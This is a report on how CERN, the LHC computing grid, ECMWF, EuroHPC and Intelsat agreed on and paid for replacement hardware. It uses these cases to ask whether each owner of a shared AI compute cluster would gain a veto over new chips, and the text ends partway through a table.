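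The double majority gave the large contributors more power. Germany couldn't block a budget alone, but it could with one or more states that together paid more than another 7.5%. Each state still formally had one vote under the convention, but the largest contributors now had something close to a shared veto over the budget.

To fit the budget, CERN planned to install only two thirds of the LHC's main bending magnets at first. The collider would run at a lower energy from 2004 and get the remaining magnets by 2008. Adams had used the same approach for the SPS. Installing equipment in stages lets owners agree on the long-lived tunnel and put off the argument about some of the equipment inside it.

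The members changed the deal after two years, while the LHC was still under construction. In December 1996 some of them insisted on paying less, while others feared that cuts would scare away partners outside CERN. Physics Today's *CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now—and Pay for It Later* reports that they compromised on lower contributions, payments spread over a longer time, and an LHC to be built in one stage by 2005. CERN later took out a bank loan, which it was still repaying in 2015.

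The LHC's first beam circulated on 10 September 2008, more than three years late. Schopper's team had used the slogan "time is our contingency" for such delays when it built LEP. A particle collider can still be useful if it opens late, but an AI cluster that took three extra years to build might open with chips that developers had nearly stopped using for frontier work.

Without an agreement in 1994, LEP would have kept running, and an upgrade due to start the next year would double the range of particle masses it could explore. The Americans, Canadians, Russians, Indians and Israelis, who all wanted to use the LHC, urged a quick decision so that support in their countries would not fade. Delay would have lost CERN some of their goodwill and perhaps their money. But Germany and Britain could hold out for six months with little harm to themselves.

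### The proposed Future Circular Collider

CERN's next machine, the Future Circular Collider, would need a new tunnel about 91 kilometres long. It would first collide electrons and positrons, as LEP did, and CERN hopes to start this in the second half of the 2040s. A proton collider would replace it in the same tunnel around the 2070s, just as the LHC replaced LEP.

The study began in 2014, and CERN published its feasibility report in March 2025. The tunnel and the first machine would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs. CERN wants to pay for much of this from its ordinary budget over many years, but it would still need billions from elsewhere.

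Germany is again the most prominent skeptic. It pays about a fifth of CERN's budget, and in 2024 an official of its research ministry said publicly that it could not pay more for the new collider. This time the dispute is about the total cost, since the site beside Geneva is hardly contested. In December 2025 a group of private donors promised about €860 million, roughly a twentieth of what CERN needs.

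In the same month, the group preparing Europe's new strategy for particle physics recommended the collider as CERN's next large project, with a cheaper version as the fallback. The recommendation does not commit any government to pay for it. The CERN Council is scheduled to decide on construction in about 2028, so in late 2026 the collider is still a proposal, twelve years after the study began.

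The members can take their time because the upgraded LHC is due to run from 2030 until about 2041. If they never agree on a successor, CERN will have no large new collider to follow it, and some of its engineers and outside users would probably leave well before 2041.

### How the computing grid renews itself

The LHC's detectors produce far more data than CERN's computers can handle, so the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid spreads the work over about 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries. CERN's centre keeps the first copy of the data. Around a dozen large national centres store further copies and reprocess the data, and smaller centres, mostly at universities, run simulations and analyses.

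Most of the centres use ordinary servers, disks and tape. They commonly replace their servers after about five years, close to the period over which the big technology companies depreciate theirs. Each centre owns its computers and buys replacements on its own schedule with money from a national funding agency, so CERN's member states don't vote on each new generation.

What the partners agree on each year is the amount of computing. The procedure has four steps:

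1. Each of the four large LHC experiments estimates how much processing, disk space and tape it will need in the following year.
2. A group of independent experts checks the estimates and can recommend less. It looks at how the experiment used its last allocation and whether it could store fewer copies.
3. A review board of the funding agencies, which meets every spring and autumn, discusses the requests and the experts' advice.
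4. Each agency pledges an amount of computing to the experiments its scientists work on. The centres are expected to have it ready by the following April.

The review board grew out of a practice that Schopper introduced for LEP. He thought scientists were sometimes too optimistic about money, so he insisted that each experiment have a finance committee made up of the agencies funding it.

The memorandum that CERN and the agencies signed states that the pledges aren't legally binding, but that the project depends on everyone keeping to it. An agency that pledges too little or delivers late pays no fine. However, the grid publishes what each centre promised and delivered, so the other agencies can see who has fallen short. An agency's own physicists also suffer when their experiment runs out of computing.

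An experiment can get less computing than it requested, either because an agency pledges less or because a centre delivers less than its agency pledged. Experiments usually adapt by borrowing spare time on supercomputers or on the computers that normally select collisions at the detector. They also delete old copies of data and run fewer simulations. In 2012 the CMS experiment recorded more collisions than it could process promptly, so it stored the extra ones and processed them after the LHC had stopped for maintenance.

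The agencies mostly plan for level spending and rely on cheaper computing for growth. If a centre spends the same amount every year, keeps its servers for five years, and gets 15% more computing for its money each year, its capacity also grows by 15% a year, because each batch it buys is about twice as powerful as the one it retires. The experiments have had to design their software around roughly this rate of growth. The world's AI computing has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so level spending would leave an AI consortium far behind.

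In the grid, partners in many countries have kept renewing short-lived computers for two decades without a binding contract or a veto over each other's purchases. They share the work, but each owns its own computers. If an agency leaves, it takes its computers with it, and the rest lose some capacity. This makes the arrangement easy to keep going, but it also means that no partner risks losing its equipment by leaving.

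Collision data also suits a distributed grid because each collision can be processed independently. A job can run in Taipei or Bologna, and losing a centre only slows the work. In a large AI training run, the chips have to exchange results at every step, which is hard to do quickly between centres in forty countries. Partners who wanted to train a frontier model would still need most of their chips at one site or a few well-connected ones. Running a finished model is more like the grid's work, because separate centres can answer separate requests.

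## Shared supercomputers in Europe: the weather centre and EuroHPC

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund together, has replaced its supercomputer about every four years since 1978. Its published histories don't mention a member state blocking a purchase or leaving because of one. EuroHPC, an EU body that buys supercomputers with groups of countries, forms a new group for each machine. Eleven countries shared its LUMI computer in Finland, but only six have joined the group for LUMI's successor.

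In both the weather centre and EuroHPC, the partners pay for one large machine at one site, as the owners of an AI cluster would. In CERN's computing grid, each centre owns its computers.

### Twelve computers in 44 years

A weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of points and calculates how conditions at each one change. The weather at one point affects the points around it, so the processors must constantly exchange results, much like the chips in an AI training run. A faster computer can handle more points, which improves the forecasts.

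The centre began on a rented computer that would have needed 12 days to produce a ten-day forecast. The first computer of its own, a Cray-1A, needed five hours. *Supercomputing at ECMWF* (Hawkins and Weger, 2015) describes the machines up to 2014, and ECMWF's *The critical role of high-performance computing in medium-range weather forecasting* continues the account to 2025.

| Computer | Installed |
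|---|---|
| Cray-1A | 1978 |
| Cray X-MP | about 1984 |
| Cray Y-MP | about 1990 |
| Cray C90 | about 1993 |
| Fujitsu VPP700 | 1996 |
| Fujitsu VPP5000 | 1999 |
| IBM Power4 | 2002 |
| IBM Power5+ | about 2006 |
| IBM Power6 | 2008 |
| IBM Power7 | about 2012 |
| Cray XC30 | 2014 |
| Atos BullSequana XH2000 | 2022 |

The Cray-1A arrived in October 1978, and the Atos system took over the forecasts in October 2022. The centre replaced its supercomputer eleven times in those 44 years, or once every four years on average. The table leaves out upgrades within a model, such as the new processors Cray put into the XC30 in 2016. Counting those, the centre had a new configuration roughly every two and a half years.

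The recent machines have stayed in service longer. Cray's contract ran until mid-2018, but its system produced forecasts until October 2022, so the centre must have extended the arrangement by about four years. The Atos system reaches its fourth anniversary on 18 October 2026. The centre put the next machine out to tender in October 2025, and the tender was still open in January 2026, according to DevelopmentAid's *ECMWF/ITT/2025/380 Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility* (2025). A successor is very unlikely to be ready by the anniversary, since the XC30 took 15 months from contract to first forecasts and the Atos system took longer.

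On the centre's own forecasting programs, the Atos system is 28 million times as fast as the Cray-1A. Speed therefore doubled every 1.8 years over 44 years, not much slower than the doubling every 1.43 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's chips. The comparison is rough, because the centre's computers have also become much bigger. The Cray-1A had a single processor, while the Atos system has over a million processor cores and weighs more than 200 tonnes.

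New machines often meant rebuilding parts of the computer hall in Reading, west of London. The Cray-1A needed electricity at a voltage and frequency that the British grid didn't supply. The Fujitsu machines used air cooling, but water cooling returned with IBM's Power6 in 2008, and the centre had to bore a tunnel under its buildings to connect the new equipment. The site still housed eleven generations of computer. Owners of older AI data centres, whose halls can't cool the newest racks, face similar rebuilding.

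The centre also had to rewrite its forecasting model when it switched to Fujitsu in 1996, because the new machines divided their memory among the processors. The rewritten model could run on other makes of computer. That presumably made it easier to leave Fujitsu for IBM six years later, and it gave the centre more bargaining power with its suppliers.

The centre has also added AI chips to the Atos system. The 2019 specification included two GPUs, and by 2025 the system had 128 A100s and 120 of Nvidia's newer Grace-Hopper chips. These chips are a small part of the machine, but they let the centre start training AI weather models without waiting for the next replacement.

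### How the members pay

The centre owned its Cray-1A but now uses service contracts, under which a supplier provides and maintains a working system for a set period. The usual target is four years of operation (Treiber, 2024, *ECMWF Site Update*). The supplier may keep legal title to the hardware, in which case the member states own little more than the right to use the machine until the contract ends.

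*ECMWF signs contract with Atos for new supercomputer*, the centre's press release as reproduced by Planet 3DNow!, puts the four-year contract at over €80 million, or about €20 million a year if spread evenly. A country that paid a fifth of the centre's budget would contribute about €4 million a year towards the computer.

As at CERN, contributions depend on national income, and new members pay extra towards earlier spending. ECMWF's *Amended Convention Establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2005) gives each member one vote on the Council, which adopts a new scale of contributions every three years by a two-thirds majority. The Council can also temporarily reduce a state's contribution in special circumstances.

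The members also agree on spending well before a computer contract comes up. They adopt a four-year programme with a spending ceiling and extend it by a year each year. Each annual budget comes with estimates for the following three years and can authorise commitments beyond its own year. The states therefore pay for a new computer through contributions they already expect to make, and the centre doesn't have to ask each government for a separate sum.

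According to Treiber, a quarter of the computing time goes to the centre's time-critical forecasting work, a quarter to the member states and the rest to the centre's research department. Every member receives the forecasts, and one country's use of a forecast takes nothing away from another's, so the members have less to quarrel over than this division suggests. Owners of an AI cluster who wanted to train separate models, by contrast, would be competing for the same hours.

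### Who can block a new computer

ECMWF's *Financial Regulations* (2026) require the Council's approval for almost any contract for goods or services above £2 million, which covers any supercomputer. Approval takes the votes of two thirds of the member states, which must together pay at least two thirds of the contributions. The Council doesn't count abstentions. It approved the Atos contract in December 2019.

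The convention includes a provisional scale of contributions for the 19 countries that drafted it. The Council has changed the scale many times since, but the original figures illustrate how the rule works:

- Germany (21.12%), France (19.75%) and Britain (16.66%) were the largest contributors. None of them could have blocked a computer alone, but any two could have done so together.
- The seven smallest contributors could also have blocked one by weight of numbers, although they were to pay only 7% of the budget between them.

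A state that loses the vote still has to pay, and it can't leave quickly. A member that gave notice in October 2026 would stay in until the end of 2028, a year longer than at CERN. It would then lose its rights to the centre's assets but still owe its share of every commitment the centre had made before it left, including any computer contract.

If the Council hasn't adopted a budget by January, the members have to keep paying, and the director-general can spend a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month, but only on kinds of expenditure that the Council has already approved in principle. The centre could therefore keep producing forecasts on the old machine while the members argued, but it could hardly sign a contract for a new supercomputer. The Cray system's extra four years suggest that the members could argue for some time before the forecasts suffered much.

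The threat to leave gives a large contributor more leverage. If departures raise the remaining members' contributions by a fifth, the centre closes unless those members vote to keep it open. On the original scale of contributions, and with an unchanged budget, the departure of either Germany or France would have reached that threshold. Britain's departure would have fallen just short, raising the others' contributions by 19.99%.

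No large contributor has carried out such a threat. The only founder to leave is Yugoslavia, whose membership the Council ended in June 2001, years after the country had broken up. The centre wrote its own histories and had little reason to dwell on quarrels, so they may leave out arguments over computers. But if a minority had blocked a purchase, there would be a gap in the series of machines, and the longest gap, from 2014 to 2022, coincides with the construction of a new building.

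Changing the treaty has taken much longer than buying computers. Norway formally proposed a set of amendments in February 2004, after two years of discussion, and Spain added a proposal about the centre's languages. The Council adopted the text in April 2005, as the UK Government's *Amendments to the Convention establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2006) records. Every member then had to accept it in writing, and it took effect only in June 2010. Meanwhile, the centre installed the Power6, which required neither an amendment nor a unanimous vote.

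### The move to Bologna

The centre's largest recent decision about a site was where to put the Atos computer. It wanted a new data centre with more room for growth, and several member states offered to host one. In 2017 the Council chose Bologna. The centre's computers had been in Reading since 1978, so the decision moved them from Britain to another member state.

Britain could have vetoed a move of the headquarters, because the amended convention requires unanimity for that. But the headquarters stayed in Reading, and the Council decides on expensive property by the same double majority it uses for computers. Separating the computer from the headquarters therefore let the members move the computer without giving Britain a veto. A country hosting shared AI chips would probably resist a move more strongly, since the chips would be the main source of its influence.

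The Italian government and the region of Emilia-Romagna developed the building. When the centre announced the contract with Atos, it expected the system to be fully operational in 2021. The first official forecasts from Bologna came on 18 October 2022, at least nine months late. The old Cray system in Reading kept running until then.

Moving the data took more care than replacing the computer. The centre sent most of its existing storage equipment and tapes to Italy by road, most of it within four weeks, and kept its services running from copies on disk. The archive held 1,300 petabytes by mid-2025, including some data from the 1970s. Both the archive and the forecasting model, in successive versions, have been kept through every change of computer. A member that left would also give up its share of the archive and the model, which don't lose their value in four years.

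### How EuroHPC divides a machine

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking dates from 2018. Its members include the EU, over 30 countries and several industry associations. According to The Standard's *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity*, it has a budget of €8.2 billion through 2027 and has established 19 support centres for companies and researchers, called "AI Factories", around 12 supercomputers.

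A country, or a group of countries, offers to host a machine and to pay for part of it. The EU regulation of 2021 that governs EuroHPC sets the terms for the most powerful ones:

- **Cost.** The EU pays up to half of the purchase price and up to half of the running costs. The host country or group pays the rest.
- **Ownership.** EuroHPC owns the machine, and the host operates it.
- **Computing time.** The EU's share of the time matches its share of the cost, and researchers from any participating country can apply for it. The countries in the group divide the remainder in proportion to what each has paid.
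- **The end.** Five years after the machine has passed its acceptance test, at the earliest, EuroHPC can transfer it to the host, sell it or scrap it. A host that takes it over pays what it is still worth. If EuroHPC scraps it, the two share the cost.

Before buying a machine, the partners agree on how they will give it up, so they don't have to negotiate over an old computer and a new one at the same time. The host can keep using the old machine for less demanding work, as the French operators of Jean Zay do with their old GPUs.

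A country outside a hosting group can still apply for computing time from the EU's half, which makes staying out less of a disadvantage. But EuroHPC's head of infrastructure, Evangelos Floros, told reporters in August 2026 that the organisation had to reject some applications because demand exceeded capacity.

### From LUMI to LUMI-AI

LUMI opened in Kajaani, in central Finland, in 2022. On 31 August 2026, EuroHPC announced a contract with the French company Bull for a second machine there, LUMI-AI. It should have ten times LUMI's capacity for AI and start operating in the second half of 2027, about five years after LUMI.

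Eleven countries paid for LUMI: Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. IT-Online's *AMD to power Europe’s next-gen LUMI-AI supercomputer* (2026) lists Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland as the six countries behind LUMI-AI. All six also paid for LUMI.

The other five haven't left LUMI, which will continue to run beside the new machine. They have stayed out of the next purchase. The announcements of LUMI-AI don't explain why, but some of the five have alternatives:

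- Sweden will host an AI supercomputer of its own in Linköping, for which EuroHPC JU (2026) signed a contract in April.
- The Netherlands is planning an AI Factory in Groningen.
- Switzerland already has Alps, a large machine in Lugano with thousands of AI chips.

Having an AI Factory at home can't be the whole explanation, because Poland and Czechia have them too and still joined LUMI-AI. It also doesn't account for Belgium and Iceland.

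Cost may have played a part. The LUMI-AI contract is worth €387.8 million, including maintenance. EuroHPC will pay half, and the six countries together will pay the other half. The main contract for LUMI was worth about €145 million. If the ten countries in the group at that time had covered half of it, they would have paid an average of about €7 million each, compared with about €32 million for LUMI-AI. The contracts may not cover the same things, and Finland probably pays well above the average in both cases, but the new machine clearly costs each country more.

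None of the five had to approve LUMI-AI, so none could delay it to get better terms. But the six had to raise the money without them. If too few countries had been willing to contribute, Kajaani might have got a smaller machine or none, and EuroHPC could have spent its half of the money elsewhere. Finland, as the host, had the most to lose.

LUMI-AI also shows how much joint owners can depend on governments and companies outside their group. ITPro's *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* reports that the French state bought Bull, the lead contractor, from the struggling technology company Atos in March 2026. France isn't one of the six owners. The AI chips come from AMD, an American company, and although the six governments need no one's permission to share a computer, they can't build the next one without a chip supplier.

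### AI gigafactories

The EU also wants much larger sites, called AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. In January 2026 it changed EuroHPC's regulation so that EuroHPC could support them. Companies would pay most of the cost, with smaller contributions from the EU and the countries involved. The gigafactories are at an earlier stage than the AI Factories, for which EuroHPC had ordered six new systems by the end of August 2026.

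EuroHPC would struggle to fund gigafactories in its usual way. Bank of Italy economists estimate that a 72-chip rack and its share of the building cost $4.5 million. At that price, a gigafactory with 100,000 chips would cost about $6 billion. Around $4 billion of that would be for servers, which the owners would have to replace after about five years. EuroHPC's whole budget through 2027 is €8.2 billion, so it could hardly pay half the cost of several such sites, let alone replace their servers. Decisions about new chips would therefore rest largely with the companies.

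### A standing budget or a new coalition

| | Weather centre | EuroHPC |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for a new machine | All members, through their yearly contributions | The EU and a group of countries formed for that machine |
| What a reluctant country can do | Vote against it, but pay if it loses | Stay out and pay nothing towards the group's share |
| If the partners can't agree | The old machine keeps running on last year's budget | The old machine keeps running, but its site may get no successor |
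| What happens to the partnership | The same members continue | The group can shrink, grow or disappear |

EuroHPC also has some standing funding, so the contrast is only partial. The EU pays its half from its long-term budget, and the countries have to raise only the other half. But that budget runs out at the end of 2027, so the EU will have to settle its supercomputer spending from 2028 in a much wider negotiation over its whole budget, including farming and defence.

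The weather centre's design looks better for a project that has to keep all its members, because replacing a computer doesn't raise the question of who belongs. Its weakness is that it makes rapid growth difficult. The Atos system was about five times as fast as the one it replaced, which had processors from 2016. Keeping pace with the recent growth in AI computing, 2.5-fold a year, would have required a more than 200-fold increase over six years. Two thirds of the members, paying two thirds of the budget, would have had to agree to a steep rise in contributions, and those who voted against it would have had to pay it too. Some of them might then have preferred to leave.

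EuroHPC's design handles rising costs better, because the countries that want a bigger machine can buy one without persuading the rest. However, the group may be different each time. This does little harm for a scientific computer, but in an AI project meant to stop any one state from controlling the technology, each country that stays out removes a check on those that remain, and the host is the country least likely to stay out.

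Neither the weather centre nor EuroHPC controls a technology that its members fear being used against them. Belgium can stay out of LUMI-AI without worrying that Finland will use the machine to threaten it, and Britain could let the weather computers go to Italy without losing its forecasts. Governments have little at stake beyond money, convenience and some prestige, so they can accept being outvoted or stay out of a purchase. They might insist on a veto over the next purchase if they thought the new chips could give the host a military advantage.

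## Intelsat: jointly owned satellites with short design lives

Intelsat began in August 1964 as a consortium of governments and telephone authorities that jointly owned communications satellites. It launched four generations of satellites in under six years, and for most of that time its members were negotiating a new constitution. The American company Comsat started with 61% of the votes and a veto over every new generation of satellites. Intelsat continued to buy satellites after the agreements of 1971 removed that veto.

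### Who owned the satellites

Congress created Comsat, a federally regulated private company, in 1962 to represent the United States in a global satellite system. Comsat sold half of its first shares to the public and half to telephone and telegraph companies.

*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) contains Intelsat's founding texts. They set a quota for each member, which determined its share of the costs, the satellites and the votes.

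| Member | Quota in 1964 |
|---|---|
| United States (Comsat) | 61% |
| Britain | 8.4% |
| France | 6.1% |
| West Germany | 6.1% |
| Eleven other European states and the Vatican | 9.9% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% |

New members could join, and each existing member's quota then shrank in proportion. But the agreement capped the newcomers' original quotas at 17% in total, so dilution alone could not push Comsat's quota below 50.6%. That minimum is close to the 52% that Forethought's draft treaty would give the United States in a shared AI project.

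Comsat was also the manager. It designed the system, ran the tenders, signed the contracts and operated the satellites. A committee of the larger members and groups of smaller ones directed its work.

### Four generations in under six years

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it seems to hang still and a ground station can keep its dish pointed at it. In the 1960s nobody could repair a satellite in that orbit, so if one failed, the owners had to launch another.

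| Generation | First launch | Design life | Actual service | Telephone circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat I (Early Bird) | April 1965 | 18 months | About 3½ years | 240 |
| Intelsat II | October 1966 | 3 years | No reliable figure | 240 |
| Intelsat III | September 1968 | 5 years | Up to about 8 years | 1,200 |
| Intelsat IV | January 1971 | 7 years | About 6 to 12 years for most | 4,000 |

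Some of these design lives are better documented than others. JPL, a NASA laboratory, lists seven years for Intelsat IV. The 18 months for Early Bird come from secondary histories such as White Eagle Aerospace's *Early Bird Satellite Launch*. Three and five years are the figures usually given for the middle generations, and they are consistent with the statement in lecture notes from RCET, an Indian engineering college, that design life rose with each launch.

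Accounts also differ on how long Early Bird was in service. Intelsat says four years and White Eagle Aerospace says 48 months, but White Eagle's own dates, 28 June 1965 to January 1969, span about 43 months. Either figure is more than twice the satellite's design life. Comsat switched it back on later in 1969, after a newer satellite over the Atlantic failed.

The later generations had mixed results. The rocket carrying the first Intelsat III destroyed itself 68 seconds after launch, according to COMSAT Legacy's *COMSAT IOT Early Chronology*. Another Intelsat III, launched in May 1969, failed in May 1977, according to the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's catalogue.

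Satellites that reached orbit often outlived their design lives, as Urenco's centrifuges did, but Intelsat replaced them early because it needed more capacity. Electronics World's *Communications Satellites* (1969) reports that Intelsat III, which had five times the capacity, replaced Early Bird after three years. Between the first and fourth generations, the number of circuits per satellite doubled about every 1.4 years. Nvidia's chips have been getting faster at roughly the same rate, while centrifuges took about fifteen years to double their output.

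In the 1960s a new generation of satellites flew about every two years, which is at the slow end of the one to two years Belfield expects between purchases for a shared AI cluster. The pace then slowed. In 1978 Comsat expected the satellites of the 1980s to carry at least 12,000 calls, three times the capacity of Intelsat IV about a decade earlier. The 1960s are therefore the better test of how partners cope with rapid replacement.

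### How the committee approved a new generation

Early Bird did not go through the full procedure. According to COMSAT (1978), the company ordered it from Hughes Aircraft in April 1964, four months before Intelsat existed, and the founding agreement obliged the other members to recognise contracts Comsat had already signed.

For later satellites, the procedure had four main steps:

1. Comsat recommended a type of satellite, and the committee chose one.
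2. The committee approved the budget, by major category.
3. Comsat consulted the committee before inviting bids for any equipment contract expected to exceed $500,000. After evaluating the bids, it needed the committee's approval to sign.
4. The committee approved the launch programme, including whose rockets to use.

The committee was supposed to aim for unanimity. When it failed, a simple majority of the votes cast settled ordinary questions, so Comsat could decide those alone as long as enough other members attended. But for all four steps above, the members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member did.

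Comsat held 61% of the votes, so a decision needed 73.5% to pass. The other members together held only 39%, so they could pass nothing without Comsat. But Comsat also needed the support of partners with at least 12.5% between them, such as Britain and France.

The Europeans held 30.5% of the votes and could block a purchase if they all voted together. Comsat could then get only 8.5 points from Canada, Australia and Japan, short of the required margin of 12.5. For the first satellites and the first global system, however, the required margin fell to 8.5 points, exactly what those three countries held, if the committee hadn't decided within sixty days. The agreement doesn't explain the lower figure, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

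Later generations had no such time limit. By then, though, new members were reducing the Europeans' share of the votes. Once countries outside Europe had joined with a little over 4% of the votes, Comsat could get the 12.5 points it needed from them and the other three, provided they all had a seat or a shared representative on the committee. The European veto therefore depended on who else belonged to the consortium, and any member of the International Telecommunication Union could join.

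Members also had some protection against rising costs. They had agreed to share costs estimated at $200 million. If the committee asked for more, each member could decline to pay, and the others could cover its part and take over the corresponding share of its quota. If total contributions would exceed $300 million, the members had to hold a special conference first. A reluctant partner could reduce its stake without holding up a purchase, much as a country can stay out of EuroHPC's next machine.

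### The quarrel over European contracts

American companies built all four generations of satellites. Hughes made the first, second and fourth, and TRW made the third. European governments were paying nearly a third of the cost at the start and wanted work for their own firms, which would have struggled to learn to build satellites without orders.

Under the 1964 agreement, Comsat and the committee were to seek the best equipment at the best price. They were to spread the work among the member countries, in rough proportion to their quotas, only if bids were "comparable" in quality, price and timely delivery. The same principle applied to major subcontracts, to the extent that it left the main contractor responsible for the job.

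Under the 1964 quotas, a strictly proportional rule would have sent 30.5% of the work to Europe, but the actual rule did not guarantee that share. A European firm that had never built a commercial communications satellite would have struggled to match Hughes on all three criteria, and as long as it kept losing, it would not gain the experience it needed to compete.

The dispute carried over into the negotiations on a permanent treaty. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, a collection from the American side, includes one position paper on procurement and another on an issue raised by CETS, the conference through which European governments coordinated their satellite policy. By then the dispute was about more than any one contract, because Comsat evaluated the bids, recommended the winner and could veto the committee's decision. An owner that lost a contract had reason to suspect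 the process even when the winning bid was better.

### What the 1971 agreements changed

The founders meant the 1964 arrangements to be temporary. The committee was to report on a permanent system by January 1969, and the members hoped to have one in force a year later. The Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements' *List of Documents* (1969) records that they met in Washington in February and March 1969. The new agreements opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect on 12 February 1973, three years later than the members had hoped.

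The delay did little harm because the old agreement stayed in force until the new one replaced it. Intelsat launched most of its third-generation satellites and the first of its fourth generation while the members were still negotiating the new agreement.

The main text, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), changed nearly everything the Europeans had complained about.

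| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the satellites | The members, in shares | Intelsat, as a legal body |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat under contract until 1979, then Intelsat's own director general |
| Largest member's votes | 61% at first, with a floor of about half | No more than 40% |
| Approving a new generation | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 points | Two thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all but three governors |
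| Awarding contracts | Best bid, with comparable bids spread by quota | Best bid, with ties settled so as to encourage worldwide competition |
| Each member's share | A negotiated quota | Its share of actual use |

The new board had about twenty governors, each representing either one large member or a group of smaller ones. If a governor's votes came to more than 40% of the total, the excess went in equal shares to the other governors, regardless of how many votes they already had.

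The second way of approving a new generation of satellites ended Comsat's veto. With 40% of the votes, Comsat could stop the others from reaching two thirds. But a purchase also passed if all but three governors supported it, however many votes those three held. To block a purchase, Comsat needed at least three other governors on its side.

The Europeans did less well on contracts. The clause about spreading work in proportion to quotas disappeared, and the new rule required open international tenders. The board could cite "world-wide competition" as a reason to prefer a European firm over another American one, but only when the bids were equally good. Europe did gain fairer judging of bids, since Comsat would eventually stop running the tenders and could no longer veto the result alone.

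### Shares that follow use

The treaty's accompanying operating agreement, reproduced by the Government of Malta, set each member's investment share equal to its percentage of all members' use. Intelsat measured use by the charges each member owed over the previous six months. It reset the shares every 1 March and whenever a member joined or left.

Members then settled up among themselves. Intelsat took the original cost of its assets, subtracted the depreciation and any debts, and multiplied the result by the change in each member's share.

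In an invented example, three members own satellites that cost $420 million, and they write off the cost evenly over seven years. After two years, the satellites are worth $300 million on the books, and Member A's share of the traffic has fallen.

| Member | Old share | New share | Settlement | Part of a new $100 million satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | Receives $30 million | $40 million |
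| B | 30% | 35% | Pays $15 million | $35 million |
| C | 20% | 25% | Pays $15 million | $25 million |

If the same change came after six years, the satellites would be worth only $60 million and A would receive $6 million. Short-lived equipment makes this kind of adjustment easier because the owners never have much remaining value to argue over. Using the figure in the accounts also means they don't have to negotiate what a used satellite is worth.

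A member could take a smaller share than its use implied, but only if other members volunteered to take on more, so these reductions left no gap in the budget. Every member had to hold at least 0.05%, even if it didn't use the satellites.

The agreement also made ordinary replacement easy. Charges to users covered depreciation, and Intelsat paid that money back to the members as a return of capital. Members' net contributions plus unpaid contracts could not exceed $500 million, but each repayment made room under this limit for new satellites, so replacing satellites at a steady cost did not require a vote of the members. The board could raise the limit by a tenth. A larger increase required a two-thirds vote at a meeting where each member had one vote, so a determined group of small users could have blocked a much more expensive generation of satellites.

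### The rules and American control

Intelsat survived large changes to the bargain between its members. Membership grew from eleven countries to more than a hundred by 1977, and the treaty's register to early 1981 records one withdrawal, by the Republic of China (Taiwan) in December 1976. The People's Republic joined eight months later, so the dispute was almost certainly about who represented China, not satellites.

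But the rules deserve only some of the credit for this. Members could leave the 1964 consortium on three months' notice, but there was little point in leaving. The satellites were built in American factories and launched on American rockets, the Delta and the Atlas-Centaur, with NASA's paid support. A country that left would have had no obvious way to build and launch its own, so the fact that members stayed is weak evidence that they were satisfied with the arrangement.

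American control is probably also the main reason satellites were replaced smoothly in the 1960s. The American owner was assured of a veto and wanted new satellites quickly, and the other members rarely had both the votes and the unity to stop a purchase. Intelsat's record therefore offers little evidence of how owners with equal power would have managed.

It doesn't explain the new treaty of 1971 nearly as well. The treaty could take effect only with the approval of members holding two thirds of the quotas, which gave the United States a veto. The Americans still controlled the rockets, but they gave up their voting majority and Comsat's permanent role as manager.

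One likely reason is that Comsat needed the European telephone authorities. It could put a satellite over the Atlantic by itself, but it could not earn money from calls unless those authorities built ground stations and sent traffic through them. Two thirds of the member states, whatever their quotas, also had to approve the treaty. American control kept the partners from leaving, but the United States had a reason to offer them better terms because they controlled their own telephone networks. The yearly adjustment of shares then changed what members paid and how much their votes counted as traffic shifted, without another treaty.

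The members owned the satellites until July 2001, when Intelsat became a private company. A small treaty body, ITSO, still looks after the orbital positions and radio frequencies that the member states hold in common. These have outlasted every satellite from the 1960s, but several positions have been lost in recent years, according to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026). In the latest case, the government responsible for registering a position asked to cancel it four days before a new protection took effect.

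## Does every hardware replacement give each owner a veto?

An owner has a veto over new hardware only if the others can't buy it without that owner's vote or money. Judging by the records, none of the six organisations in the previous sections gave every owner such a veto over ordinary replacements. But owners who can manage without new equipment can still demand better terms from those who can't. This is a bigger problem with AI chips than with centrifuges, because a cluster with old chips falls behind so quickly.

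The veto argument assumes that keeping a cluster at the frontier requires frequent hardware replacement, and that every owner must consent to each round. The evidence supports the first assumption. Epoch AI's median frontier life implies about eight rounds in thirty years, and Belfield's schedule implies fifteen to thirty. The second assumption is much weaker.

### Whose consent a purchase needs

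Political scientists have a theory of how easily countries can change their laws, and it also applies to a consortium that wants to buy chips. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change a policy. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) specifies that when a veto player is a group, it agrees by majority.

The weather centre's Council is therefore a veto player over a new computer, but no single member state is. A state can't block the vote by staying away either, because the centre's *Amended Convention* (2005) requires only that a majority of the states entitled to vote be present. All three governments must agree to Urenco's exports, so each is a veto player over them, but none has a vote on new centrifuges for an existing plant.

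The number of vetoes can also overstate how hard it is for owners to agree. Suppose three owners can each veto the budget for new chips, and each dislikes overspending as much as underspending.

| Owner | Would like to spend | Accepts, if the alternative is nothing | Accepts, if the alternative is $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 billion | Up to $4 billion | $1–3 billion |
| B | $4 billion | Up to $8 billion | $3–5 billion |
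| C | $6 billion | Up to $12 billion | $3–9 billion |

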